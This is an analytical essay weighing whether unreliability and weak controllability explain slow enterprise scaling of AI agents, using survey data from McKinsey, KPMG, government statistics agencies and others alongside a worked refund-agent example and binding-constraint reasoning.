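# Do reliability and control problems explain why companies are slow to scale AI agents?

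## The claim and the rival explanations

An AI agent is software that plans and carries out several steps of work with some independence, using tools. It runs on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude. While a chatbot might explain a shop's returns policy, an agent looks up the order, works out whether the policy covers it and issues the refund.

Agents have improved fast. According to *The State Of Agentic AI In 2026* (2026) by Forrester, a technology research firm, some now run for days, and OpenAI has kept an internal software workflow going for months with little human intervention. Yet although three quarters of the business leaders Forrester surveyed said they were adopting agents, only a small minority had them doing meaningful work beyond simple chatbots. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a survey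 by the consultancy McKinsey, found something similar. Forty percent of respondents from large companies reported scaling agents somewhere in the business, but across companies of all sizes, no more than 12 percent reported doing so in any single business function.

Companies may be slow to scale AI agents because they can't yet count on agents to do the work right every time, and can't yet control them when they go wrong. Other possible explanations are the wages of the people who check the work, old computer systems, slow organisational change, the cost of running agents, and doubts about the payoff. Most of these are probably true at some companies, so "explains" needs a careful definition.

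### An agent that issues refunds

An online shop might use an agent to handle refund requests. Amazon Web Services now sells agents for this job, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026). The shop would normally begin with a pilot, a limited trial with few users or close supervision. The agent is in production once it routinely handles real requests involving real money. Scaling comes later, when the shop extends the agent to more products, countries or departments.

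Surveys use the word "agent" loosely. McKinsey asked about systems that plan and execute several steps of a workflow on their own, while Google Cloud counted ChatGPT and Copilot as agents, as the December 2025 essay *Enterprise agents struggle to reach production or find adoption* pointed out. A company can therefore use agents heavily under Google Cloud's definition and not at all under McKinsey's.

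Suppose the refund agent gets 90 percent of requests right. That accuracy is an average, so it doesn't show which requests the agent gets wrong. Two agents with the same score on a benchmark (a standard test) can therefore need very different amounts of human checking. In one shop, the agent gets every order paid for partly with a gift card wrong and everything else right, so the shop sends gift-card orders to a clerk. In another shop, the errors can occur on any request. The agent may approve a request on Monday and refuse the same request on Tuesday, reporting the same confidence both times. With a thousand requests a week, people in the first shop need to look at only a hundred, while people in the second need to look at all thousand because nobody knows which hundred are wrong.

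Reliability is how consistently and predictably an agent does its task correctly, over repeated runs and changed conditions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws on aviation and nuclear engineering to divide it into four parts. Consistency is getting the same result on the same request. Robustness is coping when a tool fails or when a customer writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". Predictability is whether the company can tell from the agent's stated confidence when to step in. Safety, in the paper's narrow sense, is how often an agent breaks its rules and how bad the damage is when it does.

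*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study of agents that companies already run, uses an older and more compact definition from engineering, in which reliability is the probability of failure-free operation for a specified period in a specified environment. Under this definition, a company can raise reliability by narrowing the environment, without changing the model.

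Controllability is how far the operator can keep an agent within its permissions, notice when it strays, stop it and undo what it did. A very reliable agent can still be hard to control. For example, a refund agent could apply a shop's returns policy flawlessly until the shop shortens the return window from sixty days to thirty on a Friday. If the only engineer who can switch the agent off is away, it will keep paying refunds under the old rule all weekend, correctly following its instructions. The shop can't easily recover that money once it reaches customers' bank accounts. The agent's login might also let it edit customers' addresses, which it doesn't need to do to issue refunds.

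Control can partly substitute for reliability. If the shop caps each refund at $50 and delays payment by a day, it can tolerate a less reliable agent, because mistakes stay small and somebody can reverse them. Pan and colleagues found development teams deliberately making this kind of trade-off, giving up some of an agent's capabilities for more control over it.

### The claim and its caveats

Early in 2026, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan announced their measurements in a post, *New Paper*, and offered an explanation for why agents' economic effects had been gradual despite such good benchmark scores, which had puzzled people in the industry. Benchmarks report average success, which has risen sharply, but a company needs more than a good average to delegate work. If reliability has risen more slowly than accuracy, as their measurements suggest, then benchmark progress overstates how much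 work a company can safely delegate. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* shows the same pattern for models up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, though not for the stronger ones released since. It also shows that incorrect charges and refunds are the most common violation.

The three researchers called their findings tentative and the gap between capability and reliability one possible reason among several. In a footnote they wrote that reliability is "not the only factor". Benchmarks may overstate capability because test questions leak into training data, and human, social and organisational obstacles arise after someone has turned a model into a usable product. The footnote is a significant concession because it means that a perfectly reliable agent could still go unused.

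They also made a stronger claim about the future, that reliability will remain a barrier to deployment unless developers work on it separately from accuracy. They acknowledged that they could be wrong, because their choice of measures is partly subjective and accuracy might rise so high that the pattern of the remaining errors stops mattering. A shop might well tolerate random mistakes in 1 percent of refunds. They replied that unsupervised work with high stakes needs an accuracy of 99.9 to 99.999 percent, and that agents built on language models are not on track to reach it. That reply is reasonable for an industrial plant but less convincing for a $40 refund.

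Reliability could also be rising fast even if it is rising more slowly than accuracy. If the trend in the post continued in a straight line, agents would be fully reliable in about three years. Rabanser and colleagues reject the straight line because they expect going from 99 to 99.9 percent to be about as hard as going from 90 to 99. They had no measurement to support this expectation, yet much of the forecast depends on it.

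*Enterprise agents struggle to reach production or find adoption* makes the case with fewer hedges, treating reliability as the barrier. It explains even employees' reluctance, which managers often blame for failed pilots, as a sensible response to tools that keep getting things wrong. This is a good suggestion, because it means that two obstacles listed separately in a survey may really be one. But the essay relies heavily on data from Pan and colleagues, whose main results come from 86 agents that were already in production or pilots. Teams that got an agent running can describe what was hard about it, but their experience is weaker evidence of what stopped everyone else.

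### The rivals

Oversight cost is the closest rival explanation. People must check, approve and correct what the agent does, and their wages can cancel out the savings. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) identifies oversight cost and trust as the two concerns that dominate company decisions about agents. *READY or Not* (2026) shows that test scores predict this cost only loosely, since two agents with nearly equal scores needed different amounts of human review to reach the same reliability target.

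Another possible explanation is that companies have trouble connecting agents to the systems and data they need. For example, an agent can't refund an order if it can't look it up. *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026) lists old and proprietary systems, confidentiality and missing governance among the barriers that earlier studies identified.

Tara Balakrishnan, who co-wrote the McKinsey survey, says the limiting factor is increasingly "the organization's ability to absorb change". In the shop, someone has to redesign the refund process, find other work for the clerks and decide who is responsible for a bad payment.

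Running costs are easier to measure. One in five of McKinsey's respondents said that operating costs, including the cost of tokens (the units of text that suppliers charge for), had constrained their organisation's use of AI. About one in ten said that these costs had constrained its use of agents in particular.

Finally, Forrester says unclear returns keep companies in pilots because most can't justify production beyond narrow efficiency gains. It also describes a "trust tax", the cost of logging every autonomous action and defending it to an auditor, which is partly a control problem and partly an oversight cost. The practitioners in *Making Sense of AI Agents Hype* (2026) faced several obstacles at once: tools that did not fit together, some agents that met no business need, and errors and delays that reduced users' confidence.

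### When an obstacle binds

Suppose three things keep a shop from using the refund agent. The agent makes unpredictable mistakes, the payment system has no interface through which software could issue a refund, and the finance director sees no saving. Each is enough to stop the project, so the shop still wouldn't use the agent if an engineer made it perfectly reliable but changed nothing else, or if someone fixed only the payment system.

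A binding constraint is an obstacle whose removal would by itself raise adoption, even if the other obstacles remained. By that test, none of the three obstacles is binding, although all three are real. If the shop removes them one at a time, it will blame the delay on whichever it removed last. A shop that launches the week after a model upgrade will blame reliability, while a neighbour that upgraded in March and launched after repairing its payment system in June will blame integration.

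The term comes from development economics. Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005), in *Growth Diagnostics*, objected to handing governments long lists of reforms with no sense of which would do any good. In their model an economy has many distortions, such as taxes or market failures, each of which drives a gap between what an activity is worth to society and what it is worth to the people who do it. The gain from slightly reducing distortion j, whose size is τ_j, is

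λ_j − Σ_i λ_i · ∂(gap_i)/∂τ_j

λ_j is the direct benefit. The sum adds up the side effects on the gaps in other distorted activities, each weighted by that activity's λ, and these can increase the direct benefit or cancel it. For instance, cutting the tariff on an imported part can leave a country worse off if another tariff already protects the industry that uses the part, because the cut makes that industry even more profitable. Such side effects are very hard to predict, so Hausmann and colleagues advise targeting the obstacles whose removal has the largest direct benefit.

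Binding constraints need not be the largest obstacles. A country may tax foreign borrowing heavily, yet abolishing the tax will do almost nothing if few firms want to invest. Similarly, agents might be very unreliable without that being the main reason companies are slow to scale them. The warning about side effects also applies. If the shop's agent became much cheaper to run while its errors and weak controls remained, the shop might just make more wrong payments. Santos and Hani add in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth* that identifying the most binding constraint requires comparing it with the others.

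Across many companies, the test is to count how many would adopt an agent if it were perfectly reliable. In an invented example, 100 shops have no refund agent. Unreliability is an obstacle at 60 of them, but 45 of those 60 also have a payment system that no agent can reach. A survey of obstacles would correctly record unreliability at 60 shops, but a perfectly reliable agent would be adopted by only 15. If the other 45 then fixed their payment systems, they would adopt it too, and integration would look three times as important as reliability, even though those shops needed both fixes. There is little evidence on such combinations. The studies that *Agentic AI in Industry* reviews are better at identifying barriers than at showing how they interact.

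### Entry, breadth and autonomy

"Adoption" also conflates three outcomes. Entry is whether a company deploys an agent at all. Breadth is how widely it uses agents across tasks and departments. Autonomy is how much an agent does before a person must approve or intervene.

Autonomy can fall while companies go on using agents. Plumb's *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (2026) reports on organisations that already deploy autonomous agents. In July 2026, 75 percent of respondents said that they let some changes to live systems through on automated checks alone, or were building towards that within a year. In August, 56 percent said so. That is a big drop for one month, though the two survey waves may have reached rather different people. People who already use an agent can also give it more autonomy. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain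 trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises a study by Anthropic of its own coding agent, in which experienced users tended to stop approving each action, and the longest unsupervised sessions passed forty minutes. The same users interrupted more often when something looked odd.

An obstacle can limit one of these outcomes without limiting another. Unreliability need not keep the refund agent out of the shop, since the agent can draft refunds for a clerk to approve. Rabanser and colleagues argue that coding assistants spread widely despite imperfect reliability because a programmer looks at the output before it takes effect. They write that an agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable on its own. The same error rate therefore limits autonomy here but hardly affects entry. A payment system that software can't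 reach keeps the agent out however little autonomy the shop meant to allow. Running costs may go unnoticed in a pilot but limit breadth later, because the bill grows with every refund.

The outcomes also affect one another, which makes the reliability claim hard to distinguish from its nearest rival. A clerk approves every refund because the agent is unreliable, and the cost of the clerk means that extending the agent to the Spanish branch isn't worth it. The manager who turns down the extension will truthfully blame the cost of review, yet a more reliable agent might have removed most of that cost. *The Stochastic Gap* includes this link in its mathematical model, where the rule for when an agent must hand a case to a person determines both the reliability of the whole process and the expected cost of oversight. The link breaks if an auditor or regulator requires a signature for every refund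 however good the agent is. Oversight cost is then a separate constraint that a better model won't reduce. A company that names review costs as its obstacle could be in either position. Whether it cuts back on review once errors become rarer would show which.

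## How many firms run agents, and how fast the number grows

Large companies are adopting AI agents quickly, while adoption among smaller ones has barely changed in a year. The clearest evidence is McKinsey's survey, which Tinkoff and colleagues ran online from 4 May to 8 June 2026. They collected answers from 1,719 people in 97 countries, at every level of seniority, and weighted them by each country's share of world output. Just over a third of respondents worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue.

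The share of these large organisations scaling agents in at least one business function rose from 27 percent in 2025 to 40 percent in 2026. Among smaller ones, it rose from 21 to 22 percent. Most of the increase seems to have come from large organisations that were already trying agents, since the share still experimenting fell from 25 to 16 percent while the share with no agents fell only from 30 to 27 percent. Four in ten smaller organisations had no agents, so getting started is still a large part of the problem for them.

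Some of the gap between large and small is arithmetic. A company counts as scaling if it does so in any function, and large companies have more functions. Suppose every department everywhere has an 8 percent chance of scaling agents, independently of the others. A company with n departments then counts as scaling with probability

1 − 0.92ⁿ

which is 22 percent for three departments and 39 percent for six. Those are almost exactly McKinsey's two figures, although no department in this invented example is any better at using agents than another. Real departments aren't independent, since a company that has scaled agents in IT will find it easier to do so in finance, and that shrinks the effect. The arithmetic also can't explain why one group rose and the other stood still.

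That difference suggests that more reliable models aren't enough by themselves to spread agents, because small companies can buy the same models as large ones, with the same error rates. Large companies probably have more of the other things agents need, such as engineers to connect them to company systems or staff to check their work. They may also have more of the kind of work agents already do well.

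### KPMG's quarterly series

KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm, runs a quarterly survey of senior leaders at US companies with at least $1 billion in revenue. Its figures rise faster than McKinsey's but much less steadily.

| Quarter | Deploying agents (%) | Piloting agents (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 11 | 65 |
| Q2 2025 | 33 | 57 |
| Q3 2025 | 42 | 55 |
| Q4 2025 | 26 | 62 |
| Q1 2026 | 54 | 30 |
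| Q2 2026 | 53 | 35 |
| Q3 2026 | 62 | – |

In the first quarter of 2025, KPMG (2025) found that the share of companies piloting agents had risen from 37 to 65 percent, while the share deploying them had not changed. Deployment then rose quickly, and by September 42 percent of companies had deployed at least some agents, according to KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2025).

Three months later, the reported share of firms that had deployed agents had fallen from 42 percent to 26 percent. KPMG's *AI at Scale* (2026) says leading companies were not pulling back and suggests that executives had become stricter about what counts as a true agent. The share piloting agents rose over the same period, which would happen if some executives had started calling their deployments pilots. If a stricter definition did cause the drop, the 42 percent was not a reliable measure of how many firms were running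 agents.

KPMG's *Investment and AI Agent Deployment Surge as Execution Becomes the Differentiator* (2026) shows deployment rebounding to 54 percent in the first quarter of 2026, while piloting halved. The rebound is more likely to reflect a change in the survey than a real move by nearly a third of America's largest companies from pilots to deployment in about three months. KPMG had just made the US survey part of a new global one, and it questioned 237 people, up from an earlier reported sample of 130.

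The total also includes companies that may have nothing running. In the March edition of KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2026), it combines 40 percent scaling or deploying agents, 9 percent orchestrating several agents across workflows and 6 percent developing or implementing systems of multiple agents (the parts add up to 55 because of rounding). The June edition (2026) lists only 33 percent in the first group for the same quarter, under a narrower label, "scaling AI agents across multiple functions". With that figure, the first-quarter total is 48 percent, so the slight dip that KPMG reported for the second quarter was actually a rise.

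In September 2026 KPMG reported a figure of 62 percent, describing it on the same page both as "deployment" and as companies "building, testing, or deploying" agents. The broader description is hard to believe, because deployment and piloting together had already reached 88 percent in June, and testing can't have fallen so sharply while everything else grew. KPMG probably measured much the same thing as before and described it loosely.

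KPMG also reported in September that the share of companies with multi-agent systems had risen from 6 to 25 percent. In June, 18 percent were orchestrating several agents and another 6 percent were developing multi-agent systems. If the 25 percent combines those two groups, the share rose by only one percentage point, from 24 percent.

Sampling error adds to the uncertainty. The June survey had 204 respondents, so even a perfectly random sample would have a margin of error of about seven points either way. If the September sample was about as large, chance alone could produce a nine-point rise. It couldn't produce a rise from 11 percent to more than 50, so the overall upward trend is reliable, but no single quarter's change deserves much weight.

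KPMG and McKinsey ran their surveys at nearly the same time in May 2026 and asked about companies above the same revenue threshold. KPMG's figure falls from 53 percent to 47 percent if we exclude companies that were only developing or implementing multi-agent systems, compared with McKinsey's 40 percent. KPMG surveyed only American senior leaders, which could easily account for the remaining seven-point difference.

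### What the official statistics count

Government figures are much lower, even though they cover AI of every kind. The U.S. Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey asks a nationally representative sample of firms every two weeks whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17 to 20 percent said yes between December 2025 and May 2026. Among firms with at least 250 employees, 37 percent did.

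Any firm that uses agents uses AI, so these figures should cap the share of American firms running agents in the spring of 2026 at about a fifth, unless many had agents without realising that they were AI. Yet McKinsey reports that 22 percent of the smaller organisations in its survey were *scaling* agents. Both can be right because McKinsey's "smaller" group includes every organisation with less than $1 billion in revenue, including companies with hundreds or thousands of staff, whereas most firms in the Census are tiny. People who care about AI are also more likely to answer a consultancy's questionnaire about it. Nearly nine in ten of McKinsey's respondents said their organisations regularly used AI.

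Adoption rates also depend heavily on whether firms are counted equally or weighted by number of employees. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, reports that 18 percent of firms used AI in a business function around the turn of the year, or 32 percent when weighted by employees. At very large firms in information, professional services and finance, the share was 50 to 60 percent. Among firms that used AI, 57 percent used it in three or fewer functions, so limited breadth is not unique to agents.

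Workers can also use AI before their employers adopt it. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compares the Census figure for the end of 2025, about 18 percent of firms, with a survey of individuals in which about 41 percent used generative AI for work. Many of these workers are at large firms, which each count only once in the Census figure, and some use a chatbot that their employer never formally adopted.

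Until late 2025 the Census Bureau asked businesses about AI used "in producing goods or services". Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* objected that this wording confuses respondents and leaves out finance, sales and customer service. Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense software, estimated from companies' spending that 46.6 percent of businesses used AI. The objection was a good one, because TechInformed reports that the share of businesses saying they used AI almost doubled when the Bureau changed the wording to "any of its business functions". The new figure is still less than half of Ramp's, and the rest of the gap probably reflects which companies choose to be Ramp's customers.

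### Why estimates run from 3 percent to 89

Much of the range comes from differences in what is counted. McKinsey's respondents reported that between 3 and 12 percent were scaling agents, depending on the business function, and about 20 percent across the organisation as a whole. The 40 percent figure for large companies includes those scaling agents in only one function. These figures are compatible, but agents can look rare or common depending on which one a writer quotes.

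Adoption figures depend just as much on how a survey describes adoption. Novelis' *The Agent Adoption Gap* (2026) cites Deloitte's *Tech Trends 2026* as finding that 11 percent of organisations have agents in production, 14 percent have agents ready to deploy and 38 percent are piloting them. *报告：88%的受访企业表示已将代理式AI融入系统之中* (2026), from the Chinese financial newspaper 证券时报, reports a KPMG survey of 2,500 technology executives in 27 countries, 88 percent of whom said they had integrated agentic AI into their systems. Integration is a much looser standard than production, since a company could truthfully say it had integrated agentic AI after a software supplier added an agent to a product it already used.

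Even figures from a single survey can look inconsistent. KPMG's *Global leaders prioritize AI investment despite economic uncertainty* (2026) reports that 32 percent of 2,110 executives polled worldwide were deploying and scaling agents and another 27 percent were orchestrating several of them, for a total of 59 percent. But KPMG's *Global AI Pulse* (2026) reports from the same poll that 39 percent were scaling AI or driving its adoption across the organisation. Taken literally, these figures mean that more companies were scaling agents than were scaling AI. The executives presumably set a lower bar for agents, perhaps because an agent in one department was enough.

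Commercial interests can bias the figures upward or downward. Novelis cites a Salesforce finding that 89 percent of organisations are deploying agents across most or all teams. Salesforce sells agents, so it benefits if customers believe that their competitors already have them. Novelis sells help with moving from pilot to production, so it benefits if that step looks hard, and it chose the subtitle "Why Enterprises Pilot Everything and Deploy Nothing". McKinsey, KPMG and Deloitte all sell advice on adopting AI. These interests are a reason to check what question produced each figure, though they don't make the figures false.

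### The pilots that "fail"

Measuring how often AI pilots fail requires following a group of pilots until each has ended and counting those that never reached production. Surveys of what companies are doing today don't do this, so they can't confirm the popular claim that 88 percent of AI pilots fail. In Deloitte's survey, for example, 11 percent of companies had agents in production, but the other 89 percent included companies still running a pilot and companies that had never tried an agent.

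Novelis cites a separate survey of 650 technology leaders, by DigitalApplied, that put the rate of failure to get from pilot to production at 89 percent. Novelis warns that this is a vendor's survey and that readers should treat the exact number as "directional".

Figures from S&P Global Market Intelligence, which Novelis also cites, come closer to a failure rate because they count projects. The average organisation scrapped 46 percent of its AI proofs of concept before production, about half the popular figure. The 46 percent covers AI in general, and some of the scrapped proofs of concept may have usefully shown, at low cost, that an idea was bad. The even more famous 95 percent figure, from MIT's NANDA project, concerns financial returns.

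Adoption can also grow fast while many projects fail. CIO Dive reports that the research firm Gartner expects companies to cancel more than 40 percent of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027. But a company that cancels four of its ten agent projects may still count as scaling agents in McKinsey's or KPMG's survey.

### Slow compared with what

Firms have adopted AI at roughly the pace they planned. At the beginning of 2025, about 9 percent of American firms told the Census that they expected to be using AI within six months, and by the end of June about 9 percent were, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). The next forecast was a little too high. Around the turn of the year, 22 percent expected to be using AI by the summer, and in early May the rate was 19.8 percent. These figures cover AI in general rather than agents, but they are evidence against the idea that most firms are trying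 to adopt AI and getting stuck, because most had no plans to use it in the next six months.

Agents don't look slow compared with earlier AI, either. In McKinsey's surveys, the share of organisations using any AI in at least one function was 50 percent in both 2020 and 2022, then rose to 89 percent in 2026. Only 44 percent say they are scaling AI across the enterprise. Large companies are well ahead here too, at 54 percent compared with a third of smaller ones, so the gap by company size predates agents and applies to AI more broadly. Chatbots, which are simpler and had a head start, have reached the scaling phase at 47 percent of organisations, compared with about 20 percent for agents.

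Comparisons with cloud computing and earlier business software are fair only if they use similar stages of adoption. A company becomes a cloud user when it rents its first server. The equivalent for agents is the first experiment, and nearly three quarters of large companies had reached at least that stage by mid-2026. Scaling agents in a department is more like moving that department's main systems to the cloud, so comparing McKinsey's 40 percent with the share of companies that use any cloud service would make agent adoption look slower than it is. KPMG's series is less than two years old, too short to show whether growth will level off.

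Adoption lags behind what enthusiasts promised. In January 2026 KPMG's head of AI and data labs, Swami Chandrasekaran, predicted a year of "orchestrated super-agent ecosystems", but by the second quarter 18 percent of the large companies in KPMG's survey were orchestrating several agents. Managers have also overestimated how much AI would reduce their workforce. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32 percent expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce over the following year, and 14 percent later reported that it had. Tinkoff and colleagues found the same pattern among the 552 people who had answered both surveys.

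Adoption looks slowest when compared with model progress, which is the comparison Rabanser and colleagues had in mind. By that standard, a thirteen-point rise in a year at large companies is modest, and a one-point rise at smaller ones is close to nothing. But the comparison assumes that companies could adopt agents about as fast as laboratories release them. A firm that needs a year to choose a supplier, connect its systems and retrain its staff would lag behind the models even if the models never made a mistake. The McKinsey survey closed in early June 2026, so much of the scaling it recorded probably began with models that developers had since replaced.

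## What firms say holds them back

Executives at large companies mostly blame data, skills, security and the complexity of agents. People who build agents are more likely to cite unreliability. The two groups may well be describing the same failures, but surveys can't show whether they are, because the results depend heavily on who was asked and which answers they could choose from.

In September 2025, KPMG asked leaders of big American companies what made agents hard to deploy. The most common answer was the complexity of agentic systems, at 71 percent, followed by gaps in technical skills, at 55 percent. Only 14 percent named budgets, and 8 percent named a lack of trust and support from leadership. In KPMG's *AI Investment and Agent Deployment Hold Steady Amid Growing Focus on Pragmatism* (2026), 63 percent of 100 banking leaders named data readiness, while 49 percent named complexity.

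Cleanlab's *AI Agents in Production 2025* (2025) gives part of the engineers' view. Cleanlab, which sells software for catching AI errors, contacted 1,837 people and found 95 whose organisations had agents in production. Fewer than a third of the 95 were satisfied with their tools for observability (seeing what an agent did and why) and guardrails (automatic limits on what it may do). The developers whom Pan and colleagues studied ranked reliability as their biggest challenge.

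Government surveys cover AI of every kind, and many firms answer that it isn't relevant to their business. In Census Bureau data reported in Smith's *Data Show Limited AI Adoption Among North Carolina Businesses*, 63 percent of the state's firms with no plans to use AI gave this answer. In Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026), 40 percent of all businesses did. The UK government's *AI Adoption Research* found that firms most often cited a lack of identified need and limited AI skills. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, has quite different figures for firms that considered AI but decided against it. Of these firms, 70 percent lacked expertise and only 18 percent thought AI wasn't useful, according to *Why companies that considered AI decided against it* by the AI Council at BCCI, an advisory body to Bulgaria's chamber of commerce.

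| Source | Date | Who answered | Question | Answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KPMG, US | Q3 2025 | Leaders at companies with $1 billion or more in revenue | Challenges in deploying agents | Complexity 71, skills gaps 55, workforce resistance 21, budget 14 |
| KPMG, US | Q1 2026 | Leaders at companies with $1 billion or more in revenue | Barriers to demonstrating returns on AI | Difficulty scaling use cases 65, skills gaps 62, benefits hard to quantify 59, privacy and other risks 58 |
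| KPMG, US banks | Q2 2026 | 100 banking leaders | Biggest challenges in deploying agents | Data readiness 63, complexity 49, human oversight skills 41, workforce resistance 36 |
| KPMG, global | Q1 2026 | 2,110 senior executives | Risks that are the greatest barriers to AI goals | Data privacy 42, cybersecurity 42, data quality 34, regulatory uncertainty 31 |
| Cleanlab | August 2025 | 95 leaders with agents in production | Satisfaction with parts of their agent systems | Satisfied with observability and guardrails: under 33 |
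| AI Council at BCCI, Eurostat data | 2025 | EU firms that considered AI but don't use it | Reasons for not using AI | Lack of expertise 70, legal uncertainty 54, data protection 53, not useful 18 |
| Smith, Census data | Nov 2025 to Feb 2026 | North Carolina firms not planning to use AI | Reasons for not planning to use AI | Not applicable 63, lack of knowledge 22, privacy or security 22, cost 7, lack of skilled workers 6 |
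| Statistics Canada | Q2 2026 | 9,251 businesses of all kinds | Barriers that limit AI use | Not relevant 40, cybersecurity or privacy 13, cost 11 |
| UK government | Feb to May 2025 | 3,500 businesses | Barriers to adopting AI | Most cited: no identified need, limited AI skills |

KPMG's figures come from different questions. "Difficulty scaling use cases" may explain why a company can't show a return, but it can't explain why the company is slow to scale, because it restates the problem. The global question covered only risks, which ruled out answers such as weak returns. When KPMG asked the same 2,110 executives about challenges in general, 32 percent named a lack of measurable returns, 31 percent employee adoption and 27 percent integration with other new technologies.

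Cleanlab's respondents already had agents in production, so unreliability hadn't stopped them from deploying agents. Those with small deployments worried most about cost, while those whose agents handled heavy traffic worried most about delays and reliability. This is roughly what we'd expect if unreliability limits how widely companies use agents more than whether they start using them. However, Cleanlab compared different companies rather than following the same ones as they grew.

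Only about five of the 95 respondents (5 percent) named accurate tool calling as a top technical challenge. Tool calling is how an agent operates other software, for instance to look up an order. Cleanlab's chief executive thinks this is because most agents are still too primitive for the problem to arise. The result could equally mean that tool calling mostly worked.

### Firms that see no use for AI

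The 63 percent figure for North Carolina covers only firms with no plans to use AI in the next six months, which were 56 percent of the state's businesses. So about 36 percent of all businesses there said AI didn't apply to them, close to Canada's 40 percent. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* found only small differences between the state and the country in AI use and plans. About 117,000 businesses nationwide responded to the Census survey, but *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* puts the response rate at only around 10 percent.

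Eurostat gets a much lower figure because it reports these reasons only for firms that considered AI and then didn't use it. Those firms made up 11 percent of EU firms with ten or more employees in 2025. Another 20 percent used AI. The remaining 69 percent or so had neither used nor considered it, so they gave no reason. A roofing company that has never thought about AI would probably count as "not applicable" in North Carolina and wouldn't appear in Eurostat's answers.

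The percentage of firms reporting a problem depends on whether it is a share of all firms or only of those that have considered AI. Markeviciute (2026), in *Why European businesses are not using AI tools*, notes that only 1.55 percent of large European companies, those with over 250 employees, called AI not useful, and takes this as a sign that most understand its potential. But that is a share of all large companies, including those that never had to answer. In Bulgaria, only 3.6 percent of all firms blamed a lack of expertise, less than half the EU figure of 7.8 percent. Among firms that had considered AI, the figure was 73 percent in Bulgaria and 70 percent in the EU. Bulgaria's share of all firms is lower because fewer firms there have considered AI, not because they have fewer skill problems.

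Canadian businesses also seem to discover obstacles by trying AI. Businesses in information and cultural industries were the most likely to use it, at 42 percent, and also the most likely to name security or privacy, cost, regulation and a lack of skilled workers as barriers. Naming a barrier therefore doesn't show that it slowed a business's adoption. Businesses with at least 100 employees were less likely than those with one to four to call AI irrelevant (21 percent compared with 41) but more likely to name security or privacy as a barrier (30 percent compared with 12).

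Some firms that say AI is "not relevant" may mean it isn't good enough, like an accountant who wouldn't trust it with a tax return, but Canadian evidence suggests that this is uncommon. In 2024 Statistics Canada reported that 74 percent of firms with no plans to use AI said it wasn't relevant, while under 9 percent said the technology wasn't mature enough. Those answers predate most of today's agents, but it is still hard to believe that unreliability is the main reason most small firms have no AI. The answers are little help in explaining why a bank with twenty pilots has only two agents in production.

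### One failed pilot, four answers

Suppose an online shop tries a refund agent on 1,000 requests a month. The shop's server holds both the current returns policy and last year's, and the agent sometimes follows the old one. Nobody can predict when it will do this, so a clerk checks every decision.

Before the pilot, a clerk handled each request for $3. Now the agent costs 50 cents a request to run and checking its work costs $2, which saves the shop 50 cents a request, or $500 a month. The supplier charges a fixed fee of $1,500 a month, so the shop loses $1,000 a month. If nobody had to check the agent's work, the shop would save $1,000 a month. The shop ends the pilot, and a survey company calls to ask what went wrong.

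The engineer says the agent is unreliable because it gives different answers to the same request. The data manager blames the two contradictory policies. The head of IT says nobody on the staff knew how to test an agent, and that a competent tester would have found the old policy in a day. The finance director says there was no return. All four are right, and the survey would record unreliability, bad data, missing skills or poor return depending on which of them answered.

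All four obstacles to this pilot pass the test for a binding constraint, because removing any one of them would have saved it. The shop could have used a model that always noticed which policy was current, deleted the old file, hired the tester, or found a supplier that charged $400 a month. By contrast, the shop whose payment system no agent could reach needed several changes together. If 100 shops had this same pilot and each could tick every answer that applied, all four obstacles would score 100 percent. Readers couldn't tell from those scores that one obstacle could be fixed for free by deleting a file.

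"Complexity" would also be a fair answer. The shop failed to make an agent, a policy library, a payment system and a queue of checks work together. An executive who doesn't know exactly why may well choose a word that covers every possible cause. Of the leaders KPMG surveyed in 2025, 71 percent chose complexity, and some of them probably meant that their agents behaved unpredictably. In the same survey, 61 percent said they were not yet comfortable with autonomous agents and would require human oversight, up from 45 percent a quarter earlier. But discomfort can also come from unclear legal liability, and complexity can simply mean having too many old systems.

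Resistance from employees is similarly ambiguous. When KPMG asked American leaders in spring 2026 about the reasons for it, 55 percent named fear of losing a job, 53 percent named trust and ethical considerations, and 51 percent named extra workload or complexity. A clerk who spends all day correcting an agent's refunds could have the last two complaints, and a more reliable agent would ease them, but it would not ease the fear of losing a job.

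### The replies on offer

Surveys that ask firms why they don't use AI can miss reliability problems if they don't list them as an answer. The Census Bureau's 2023 questionnaire, available on omb.report, offered reasons such as no application to the business, a shortage of skilled workers or data, lack of knowledge, expense and immature technology. A manager who had tried AI and found too many mistakes would probably have ticked "This technology is not mature", as would managers who had never tried it and were waiting for it to improve. Eurostat's list has no option for immature technology. Its eight reasons cover expertise, data, incompatible equipment, cost, legal uncertainty, data protection, ethics and lack of usefulness.

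Splitting an obstacle into several answers can make it look smaller. Eurostat's "lack of relevant expertise" could cover both not knowing what AI can do and having nobody able to install it. The American questionnaire lists these separately, and in North Carolina 22 percent chose the first and 6 percent the second. This explains part of the gap with Eurostat's 70 percent, but most of it is probably because Eurostat asked firms that had considered AI, while the American survey asked firms with no plans to use it.

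Survey results also depend on how strongly a concern is worded, so they can be used to show that security worries a minority of executives or nearly all of them. In early 2026, 33 percent of the executives in KPMG's global sample called data security, privacy and risk a "great concern" influencing their AI strategy. In the same sample, 42 percent named data privacy among the greatest barriers, and 75 percent expressed concern about AI risk and security in some form. At big American companies, 91 percent said that such concerns would influence their strategy over the next six months.

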